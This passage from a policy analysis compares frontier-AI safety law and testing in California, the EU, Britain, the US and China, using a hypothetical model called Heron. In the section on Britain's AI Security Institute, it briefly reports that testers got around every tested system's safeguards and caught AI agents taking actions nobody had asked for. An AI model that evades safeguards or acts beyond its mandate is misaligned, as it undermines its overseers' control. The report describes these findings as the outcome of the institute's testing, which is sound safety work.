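The comparison with moderation policies comes from the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, the panel suggested that a state could make companies disclose policies they already had, but could not make them address politically charged topics the state had chosen. A safety framework partly describes existing policy, but SB 53 also prescribes the topics, including how a company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

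Heron's transparency report would contain both kinds of statement. "Heron answered 70% of the questions on a virology test" is a fact about a product. "Heron is unlikely to help a small group create a pathogen" is a prediction about people the company doesn't control, and it resembles both Scope 3 reporting and the disclosures under SB 261. California could answer that the prediction concerns the company's own product, whereas SB 261 concerns how climate change might affect a business. Buyers of a model also have a more direct interest in its dangers than investors have in a supplier's emissions. This is a good answer, but the panel's dislike of compelled predictions makes the outcome uncertain.

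A lack of evidence could be California's bigger problem in defending SB 53. The state could cite measured reductions in emissions to defend its Scope 1 and 2 disclosure rules, but SB 53 is too new for a comparable study of catastrophic risk, and no study could measure a decline in a type of catastrophe that has never happened. The state would have to rely on intermediate effects, such as whether companies test more carefully once they have to publish safety information.

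The ruling also makes disclosure requirements look legally riskier. The judges mentioned regulating emissions directly as a less restrictive way to cut them than SB 261. By that logic, a law requiring safeguards against pathogen misuse might face a weaker free speech objection than a law requiring companies to publish their opinions about such misuse. Because the state laws require disclosure instead of banning releases, they are easier to defend against the interstate commerce objection but harder to defend against the free speech objection.

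No one has sued over SB 53, but that is only mildly reassuring. SB 261 had been law for 25 months when the Ninth Circuit suspended it, and in early December 2026 SB 53 had been law for 14. xAI's challenge to California's law on training data will probably give the next indication of whether such laws can survive in court. A district judge refused to block that law in March but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois, so the same duty could survive in one state and be struck down in another.

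### Differences between climate rules and AI laws

California needs a federal waiver to set its own car emissions rules, but SB 53, its frontier AI law, rests on the state's ordinary power to legislate. Congress recognized California's authority over car emissions in a statute, and courts have upheld that authority for decades. No federal statute recognizes a state's authority over frontier AI, which seems to be a weakness in the AI laws. However, needing a waiver also made the emissions rules vulnerable, because Congress found a way to cancel the waiver by simple majority. SB 53 has no waiver for an agency to withdraw, and a preemption bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

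The number of regulated companies also matters. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675 (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). There are probably fewer than ten large frontier developers. A law that burdens thousands of businesses gives national trade associations a reason to sue, while several of the companies under SB 53 have publicly supported it. But support from so few companies is less secure, because if two or three leading developers changed their minds, most of the industry would oppose the law. In the car industry, California had the support of five manufacturers even when others opposed it.

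Climate rules are backed by older institutions than AI rules are. California has regulated vehicle pollution statewide since 1957, its Air Resources Board has engineers who can test cars, and other states have copied its standards for decades. New York's AI office hired its first full-time employee only this year, and California sends incident reports to an emergency agency with no comparable history of supervising developers. Fewer officials, suppliers and advocates depend on a new programme, so repealing it upsets fewer people.

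Finally, voters can notice cleaner air where they live, and California has seven of the country's ten worst areas for ozone pollution. A law that helps prevent an AI catastrophe produces no visible improvement. This difference is smaller than it appears, however, because greenhouse gas limits also mainly benefit people elsewhere, and California has defended them for years. Local benefits also didn't save the truck standard on smog-forming gases in 2025. For AI laws, incidents such as the Hugging Face attack may create public support that an abstract risk could not.

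### Survival in law and in effect

The climate record moderately supports the prediction that the AI laws will remain in force. State climate rules that needed no federal permission have mostly lasted, and the frontier AI laws need none either. The prediction is weakest for the published risk assessments because of the disclosure ruling, and Congress could preempt any of the laws if it had enough votes.

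The record doesn't support the stronger prediction that the laws will keep their practical effect. California's car standards mattered because they changed what manufacturers built, but they directly covered only about two fifths of the national market. The AI laws cover the whole market for a model but require much less of its developer, and a court could reduce those requirements further. If a judge applied the November ruling strictly to SB 53 and Heron then attacked the power station by itself, its developer would still have to report the attack to California, but might never have had to publish its estimate of the likelihood of such an attack.

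## How the United Kingdom diverged from the EU

Britain and the EU worry about many of the same dangers from frontier AI, though Britain's list has become shorter. They differ mainly in their methods. The EU imposes legal duties, while Britain relies on a government institute that tests models if their developers agree. Britain set up the institute in 2023, before any American state had rules on these dangers in force and almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Britain still has no law on the subject, although its government promised one in 2024.

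### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. Several leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Sunak had said Britain would not rush to regulate, so its approach was voluntary from the start.

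By the Paris summit of February 2025, Labour was in power under Keir Starmer. Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, signed. The British government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Unlike Vance, it did not object to regulation. Taken at face value, its explanation means that Britain found the declaration too weak on the dangers. But refusing to sign also kept Britain aligned with the Trump administration, and the public explanation doesn't show which motive mattered more.

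Three days after the summit, the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US government made a similar change four months later. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and continued to study weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Signatories of the EU code also have to look for risks to fundamental rights, so Britain's aims moved away from the EU's on social harms, but much less on catastrophic risk.

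In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the UK and US governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. It covers AI, nuclear power and quantum computing, and provides for cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The deal is not legally binding, and the US paused it in December 2025 over a trade dispute.

### The promised bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That July the government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to establish such a law, but it listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would come within a year, and that it would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the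 bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill, which would also cover copyright, for the next session of Parliament.

That session had still not produced a law by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published its report on AI safety. The report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

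Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes how he split responsibility for technology policy across government. He abolished the technology department, and by September parts of it had still not been reassigned, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). This probably made a complicated bill harder to prepare, though Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table.

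Ministers have since sent mixed signals. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference that autumn he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement, because the risk of a civil suit for training on unlicensed material is not a ban. The argument is also irrelevant to most of the models that Britons use, since their developers train them abroad. Getty Images abandoned part of its British copyright case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

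On 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The amendment is the closest Britain has come to a frontier AI law. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalize those that refuse. If a power company used Heron, Heron's developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier.

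Smith opposes the clause and complains that Parliament had only one real chance to scrutinize it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim more mildly, as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them. Ministers also planned to consult the industry and write secondary legislation, the detailed rules that a statute authorizes, so the clause alone would not set out what developers must do. The government said in the Cabinet Office's October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that it would consider loss of control and near-miss reporting as part of this work. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to report near misses in general, so Britain could eventually have a broader reporting rule than either, at least for models that essential services use.

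But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general law on frontier AI. He said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). This statement is compatible with the amendment if the government wants powers over suppliers to essential services without a general duty to test every frontier model. That would still be much less than the 2024 manifesto promised.

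### What the institute can do

AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Its staff measure what models can do, try to defeat their safeguards and study how they behave when they work alone. The institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some newer systems took far more effort. More recently, two OpenAI tools broke its hardest hacking test in five hours, Constantin reports. Its testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for.

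The institute has no power over developers. If Heron's developer refused to let it test the model before the release on 4 October 2027, the institute could ask ministers to put pressure on the company, or wait and test the public version, with its safeguards in place, like any other customer. If it then found that Heron gave dangerous help with pathogens, it could warn the developer and the government, but it could not fine the company or order it to withdraw the model.

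| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Technical capacity | More than 100 technical experts; regular tests of frontier models | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom work on other subjects; can appoint outside experts; no formal evaluation announced |
| Access before release | By agreement | No routine testing; signatories of the code send a safety report by release day |
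| Publication | Publishes some of its findings | Receives detailed reports that mostly stay confidential |
| Sanctions | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |

Judging by the public record, AISI is better at testing models, but the AI Office has more regulatory power. When the voluntary system works, AISI can examine a model weeks before the AI Office receives a report on it. The AI Office is better placed to act when a company refuses to cooperate or wants to release a model despite bad test results.

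British law has a similar gap in incident reporting. If criminals used Heron to damage a British power station, existing network security rules would probably require the station's operator to report the attack, but no British law would clearly require Heron's developer to report the model's role in it.

### Whether voluntary access has held

Voluntary access lasted almost three years before a serious failure. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The model was Mythos 5.1, and this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

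Two weeks later, the problem also affected OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior US official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies". The companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September.

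On 12 October Narayan announced that Britain would keep its early access after all. He said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The government said the same day that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models. If it meant the models released in September, the testing began only after the public had them, too late to influence the decision to release them.

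The arrangement therefore recovered within weeks, but it failed for some of the most capable models then available. Developers' refusal was only part of the cause, because Britain's access also depends on the goodwill of the US government, over which the institute has no more legal leverage than over the companies.

### The case for voluntary testing

Reynolds's main argument against a legal duty is that developers might respond by leaving, in which case Britain would have "lost access to the frontier models", as he told the BBC. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. Britain needs those tools for defence as well as growth. In two government pilots, frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in public computer systems.

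The size of this risk is uncertain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. This gives the government some support, since the EU has more binding rules and more delays. But the difference is only four percentage points, and the UK has no frontier AI statute that could explain its 7%. Counting releases may also understate the harm, because losing one leading model for six months could matter more than losing several minor ones.

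Narayan argues more convincingly that a law achieves little if the state can't enforce it. He gives the example of the factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws to protect child workers had failed. Britain has built up expertise before legislating, and a regulator without that expertise might accept whatever a developer claims in its report. But unlike the factory inspectors, the AI Security Institute has no statute to enforce.

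The government also argues that no single country can deal with the problem. Reynolds said in an interview that it is "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "new global code" for AI. A code that bound the United States and China would do more than any British statute, but neither country has shown much willingness to accept binding limits.

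### The case for a statute

The MPs' committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, argues that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also leaves open what happens when the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access, stop a release or protect whistleblowers. Its recommendations include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but it says that no single approach would be enough. Reynolds's remark that a law would not make the risks disappear therefore does little to answer the committee's argument.

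EU law at least partly fills several of these gaps, notably those on access, incident reports and the power to withdraw a model. It is weaker on liability, because the Commission abandoned its proposed directive, and it may not cover models that a company never releases.

The committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, which it describes as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. That makes enforcement harder, but the UK could still pass a law. The EU applies its rules to any company that offers a model on its market, and the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can likewise set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a developer would lose less by leaving. Copying existing EU duties would make developers less likely to leave, because those that already comply would have little extra work.

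A statute would not have solved September's problem by itself. If British law had required Anthropic and OpenAI to submit their new models while the White House was asking them to wait, the companies would have had to disobey one government or delay their British releases. But the law would have given Britain bargaining power that it lacked under the voluntary system, which let the companies follow the White House's request and still sell their models in Britain from the day of release.

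### How far EU rules reach British companies and users

British developers, like others outside the EU, have to follow EU rules when they offer a general-purpose model there. A British company that sells a model only in the UK and rules out its use in the EU doesn't have these duties. Google DeepMind, the most prominent AI laboratory headquartered in London, belongs to Google, which has signed the EU code.

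Heron's developer would not train a separate model for Britain, so safeguards added to satisfy the AI Office would probably protect British users too. But the developer sends its report to the AI Office and does not have to send the British government a copy. If the Commission ordered Heron off the EU market, the developer could lawfully keep selling it in Britain.

### Between keeping safety and dropping it

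If governments were divided into those that kept AI safety and those that dropped it, Britain would be in the first group. Its government pays more than a hundred experts to look for catastrophic risks and openly discusses loss of control. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reports that Burnham warned in December 2026 that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm.

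Britain has never had a frontier AI statute for developers to obey or officials to enforce, so it has no rule to describe as "kept", and the four senses of persistence barely apply. Labour has dropped the binding law it promised, at least for now, but the testing programme has outlasted two prime ministers. Britain is still concerned about frontier AI and retains much of its expertise, but it has not placed obligations on developers.

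## Whether the West can be treated as one actor on AI safety

Britain kept testing models but did not pass the law it had promised. The EU kept its law but postponed parts of it. The US federal government ended its one reporting duty, while California and New York created new ones. The reversal claim groups all of these governments as "the West", which makes sense only if they act together.

After January 2025, the EU, the US federal government, the US states and Britain did not act together on AI safety. They had no procedure for making decisions that bound them all, as the EU has for its members, and they did not agree on a common position and keep to it, as allies do under a treaty.

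Some transatlantic links survived. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* disputes the European perception of a "full-scale American retreat" and points out that the United States stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, along with eight other countries and the EU. But the network, which has dropped "safety" from its name, exists to improve the science of evaluation and does not set its members' policies.

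### The objection, premise by premise

The claim's first premise, that the West led on AI safety until the end of 2024, is true if any Western government led, even without a common decision. Several did, in different ways. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, the EU passed the AI Act, and the United States brought the AI safety institutes together.

The premise that the West dropped AI safety in 2025 is much more demanding than the premise that it led before then, because it requires all, or at least most, of the governments that had led to have stopped. Washington comes closest to having done so. In this argument, the whole West therefore gets credit for what any member did before 2025 and blame for what one member did afterwards.

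The claim that the West stopped leading on AI safety in 2025 needs to use "the West" in the same sense throughout. If the term means at least one Western government, the West led before 2025 and did not stop. If it means the US federal government, it is much more plausible that the lead ended in 2025, but the claim is then about one government rather than the West as a whole.

The conclusion that China and the West traded places also holds only if both sides changed position on the same subject. The UN speeches of September 2025 were about multilateral oversight of AI, which a government can support without restricting its own developers. California does restrict developers, but as a US state it does not set foreign policy on such oversight.

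### Washington's special position

One reply is that the US federal government's position is the only Western one that matters much, because the leading developers are American. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the few American laboratories that do most frontier training.

An episode in June 2026 supports this reply. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government cited national security and lifted the restrictions after about three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. No other Western government has restricted a frontier model so abruptly.

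But the order shut out Germans as well as Chinese. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains that the EU joined that month, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. The episode is good evidence that the US has more power over AI than any other Western government, but it is also evidence against treating the West as one actor. The order restricted who could use Anthropic's models but did not require the company to make them safer.

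The developers don't always share Washington's view. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI supported slowing frontier development so safety research could catch up, while Trump rejected the idea, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

Congress could also override the state laws, though it has not done so, and the federal rules that replaced them might be stricter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block the release of dangerous models, a power no state has now.

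The reply is most persuasive on diplomacy. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California cannot negotiate a limit on AI with China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) makes a similar point in its title. The federal government represents California in such talks, but not the EU or the UK. States can still cooperate with foreign governments less formally. The German Marshall Fund suggests that European officials work with the California and New York offices that receive incident reports, and that they call the subject "catastrophic risk" because "AI safety" has become politically contentious.

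### A common direction without a common decision

Governments can also move in the same direction without agreeing to. *Becoming Ungovernable*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, compares the latest policy steps in Washington, Brussels and London and concludes that all three governments retreated.

This reply avoids the objection that the West made no common decision. The Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026) argues that convergence is more durable when institutions reach similar priorities independently, because negotiated agreements can collapse when a government changes. By that reasoning, a Western turn towards competitiveness could outlast Trump's presidency even though nobody negotiated it.

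The evidence supports a modest version of this argument. Nearly every Western government discussed here has asked less of AI developers than it once planned to. California's legislators gave up their release ban, the European Commission withdrew its liability proposal, and Britain has no frontier AI law. Illinois, which added an audit requirement, is the main exception. Even so, developers faced more binding duties on catastrophic risk in December 2026 than in January 2025, because most of the earlier plans had never become law.

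The three retreats in the newsletter article may also share a cause. The Trump administration lobbied against the EU code, and British ministers reportedly delayed their bill to stay in line with Washington. If American pressure partly explains the EU and British retreats, the three cases are weaker evidence of a general Western shift than three independent decisions would be.

### How writers on technology policy use "the West"

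Some analysts think the West should act as one on AI but describe it as failing to do so. Chhangani and Kumar, in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, argue that the United States and the EU have broadly similar goals but differ on how to reach them, which threatens "what should be a unified Western approach".

The phrase "the West" is also useful in lobbying. In an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen warned of China winning global dominance while "the United States and the West" do not. This treats the West as one side in a contest, so a European law that slows American companies looks like an ally's mistake rather than a separate policy.

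Writers who compare AI laws tend to describe three approaches, those of the EU, the United States and China. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* attributes the differences partly to values, contrasting a European emphasis on rights with an American emphasis on markets. The Chinese business outlet Yicai uses the same division in *全球AI治理三大模式急需走向合作与共振* (2026), whose title calls for the three models to cooperate, and Euronews uses it in *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026).

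Three categories are better than two, but they leave out Britain and still treat the United States as one actor. "Market-driven" describes the White House much better than it describes the California and New York legislatures.

The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Russian government helped to found, questions the assumption that "the West at large will inevitably go with the US". Russia has an interest in a divided West, but the council's doubt fits what happened at the Paris AI summit, where the EU signed a declaration that the US and UK refused to sign.

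"The West" could become a more useful category. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith argue in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the Democratic victory in the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. If the US and the EU then adopted common rules, a statement about the West would describe a decision both had made.

### Summits, laws and tests

The relevant actor depends on the question. For speeches and treaties, it is usually the national government, or the EU where it acts as a bloc. For legal duties, it is whichever authority has jurisdiction over the developer, which may be a US state. For testing, it is a particular institute, whose access to models depends partly on the companies.

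The reversal claim is strongest on arguing for safety at summits, at least for 2025. American officials disparaged safety in Paris and rejected global governance at the UN, while China supported multilateral oversight. But a government can support international institutions without being concerned about catastrophe. In consultations for the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI, governments' top priority was helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. China presented its new World AI Cooperation Organization largely as a way to provide this help. The same article summarizes a July meeting where speakers noted that the organization had no Western members and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of commitments.

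The American position has also changed since 2025. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* contrasts the administration's apparent opposition to limits on developers that year with its interest in talks after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the sidelines of the Beijing summit in May that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking". Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* also finds Washington willing to accept voluntary coordination.

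The EU and California have laws in force that require AI developers to address catastrophic risk, while China has mostly addressed it in non-binding documents.

China does have extensive binding rules on other risks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls them the most detailed in the world and describes mandatory registration and testing of models. The early rules were meant to stop AI from disrupting the state's control of information. Regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots, and they are developing safeguards for AI agents. If these rules count as AI safety, the claim fails for a different reason, because China began introducing them about four years ago, well before the two sides supposedly switched places.

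The United States and Britain have kept testing frontier models since 2025, and the American programme has added companies. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models. The institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 a few months later, so whether the West can be treated as one actor on AI safety can change quickly.

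Chinese regulators, unlike American and British testers, have the legal power to require tests. However, Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China, and hopes the two countries will share methods of testing for abilities such as evading human control. There is little public evidence on how thoroughly Chinese officials test for such abilities.

| | Argues for safety at summits | Binds developers on catastrophic risk | Can test frontier models |
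|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | No in 2025; talks with China in 2026 | No general duty | Yes, by agreement with developers |
| US states | Cannot make treaties | California does; New York and Illinois will from January 2027 | No state testing institute; Illinois requires private audits from 2028 |
| EU | Signed the Paris declaration | Yes | Can demand access; has announced no formal evaluation |
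| Britain | Refused to sign in Paris; plans a global code for 2027 | No | Yes, by agreement, with a lapse in September 2026 |
| China | Yes, with an emphasis on access and development | Mostly through non-binding documents | Can require tests; their depth on catastrophic risk is unclear |
| **Reversal claim** | **True of Washington and Beijing in 2025, on multilateral oversight; unclear since; false of the EU** | **False** | **False of the US and Britain; unclear for China** |

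### China's own divisions

Dividing the West into four governments while treating China as one would be unfair. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a comparison of four regulatory systems, comes close to doing this by listing federal agencies and state-level bodies for the United States but summing up China's system as "centralized, top-down oversight".

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) finds that China's cyberspace, industry and market regulators still have overlapping mandates on AI, despite proposals to centralize them. Five national ministries and agencies organized the 2026 Shanghai conference with the city's government. It is debatable who issued China's best-known statement on the subject, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025. Premier Li Qiang presented it, but Just Security, an American law and policy journal, says it came out through the Shanghai conference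 "rather than the Chinese government directly". The journal reads the plan more as a sign of where policy is heading than as a set of instructions.

Local and central officials can also disagree. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how technology companies and local governments widely adopted OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a user's computer, before central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies over data security. The paper cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that the Chinese state has conflicting roles in AI because it makes policy and regulates companies while investing in them, supplying them and buying from them. An official who wants strict testing may therefore have to persuade colleagues who want the same company to grow.

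China's companies and scholars have positions of their own. Tanner and colleagues report a view that Chinese developers talk about superintelligence much as American ones do, while state policy focuses on spreading AI through the economy. Leading Chinese AI experts built the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the Western institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it faces substantial challenges at home. Foreign specialists also disagree about the government's intentions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low. Some participants in the July meeting thought that recent model releases and American actions might already be changing Chinese policymakers'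 minds, while others expected policymakers to wait for evidence of human-level AI.

The claim that China took up AI safety is fairly accurate for Chinese diplomats and the drafters of policy documents. It is doubtful for Chinese developers, few of which publish safety reports, and premature for binding Chinese law on catastrophic risk.

China's central government can overrule its ministries and provinces, as it did with OpenClaw, but no authority can overrule both the EU and California. It is therefore more reasonable to hold China's central government responsible for what the country as a whole does than to hold anyone responsible for what the West does. However, the Chinese government hasn't necessarily settled a disagreement just because it has the power to.

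### Counting one law several times

The EU's AI Act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act apply to much the same few companies, and the three state laws share most of their text. Defenders of the West's record can therefore overstate it by citing the four laws as separate proofs of commitment. The German Marshall Fund calls the New York and California laws "almost identical" and found similar bills in seven other states, many of them with the same language.

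Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that American legislators take catastrophic risk seriously, and believes a state is three times as likely to pass a frontier AI safety law if they do. One law raises the odds that they do to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Three independent laws raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), or about 96%. But if New York and Illinois would have copied California whatever their legislators thought, their laws add no evidence and the probability stays at 75%.

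The state laws are only partly independent of one another. New York's legislature acted on its own when it passed its original, stricter bill in June 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly copies California's law. Illinois also borrowed heavily but added an audit requirement. The sponsorship of state bills is some evidence of interest in both parties. Of the nine bills the German Marshall Fund counted, Democrats sponsored four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both.

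The number of laws matters less to a developer than what they require together. Heron's developer could satisfy most of the three states' requirements with one framework, one transparency report and one procedure for reporting incidents within 72 hours. If a fourth state passed the same law, the developer would have another office to notify, but the public would gain hardly any protection against a pathogen. The EU code adds more because it requires independent evaluators and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable.

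Laws with the same content can also be lost together. If each of the three state laws had an independent 30% chance of disappearing by 2028, the chance of losing all three would be under 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the only threat were a federal law that preempted all three, with a 30% chance of passing, the chance would be 30%. The EU's rules are a more independent safeguard because Congress cannot repeal them, although the US government can still press the EU to weaken them.
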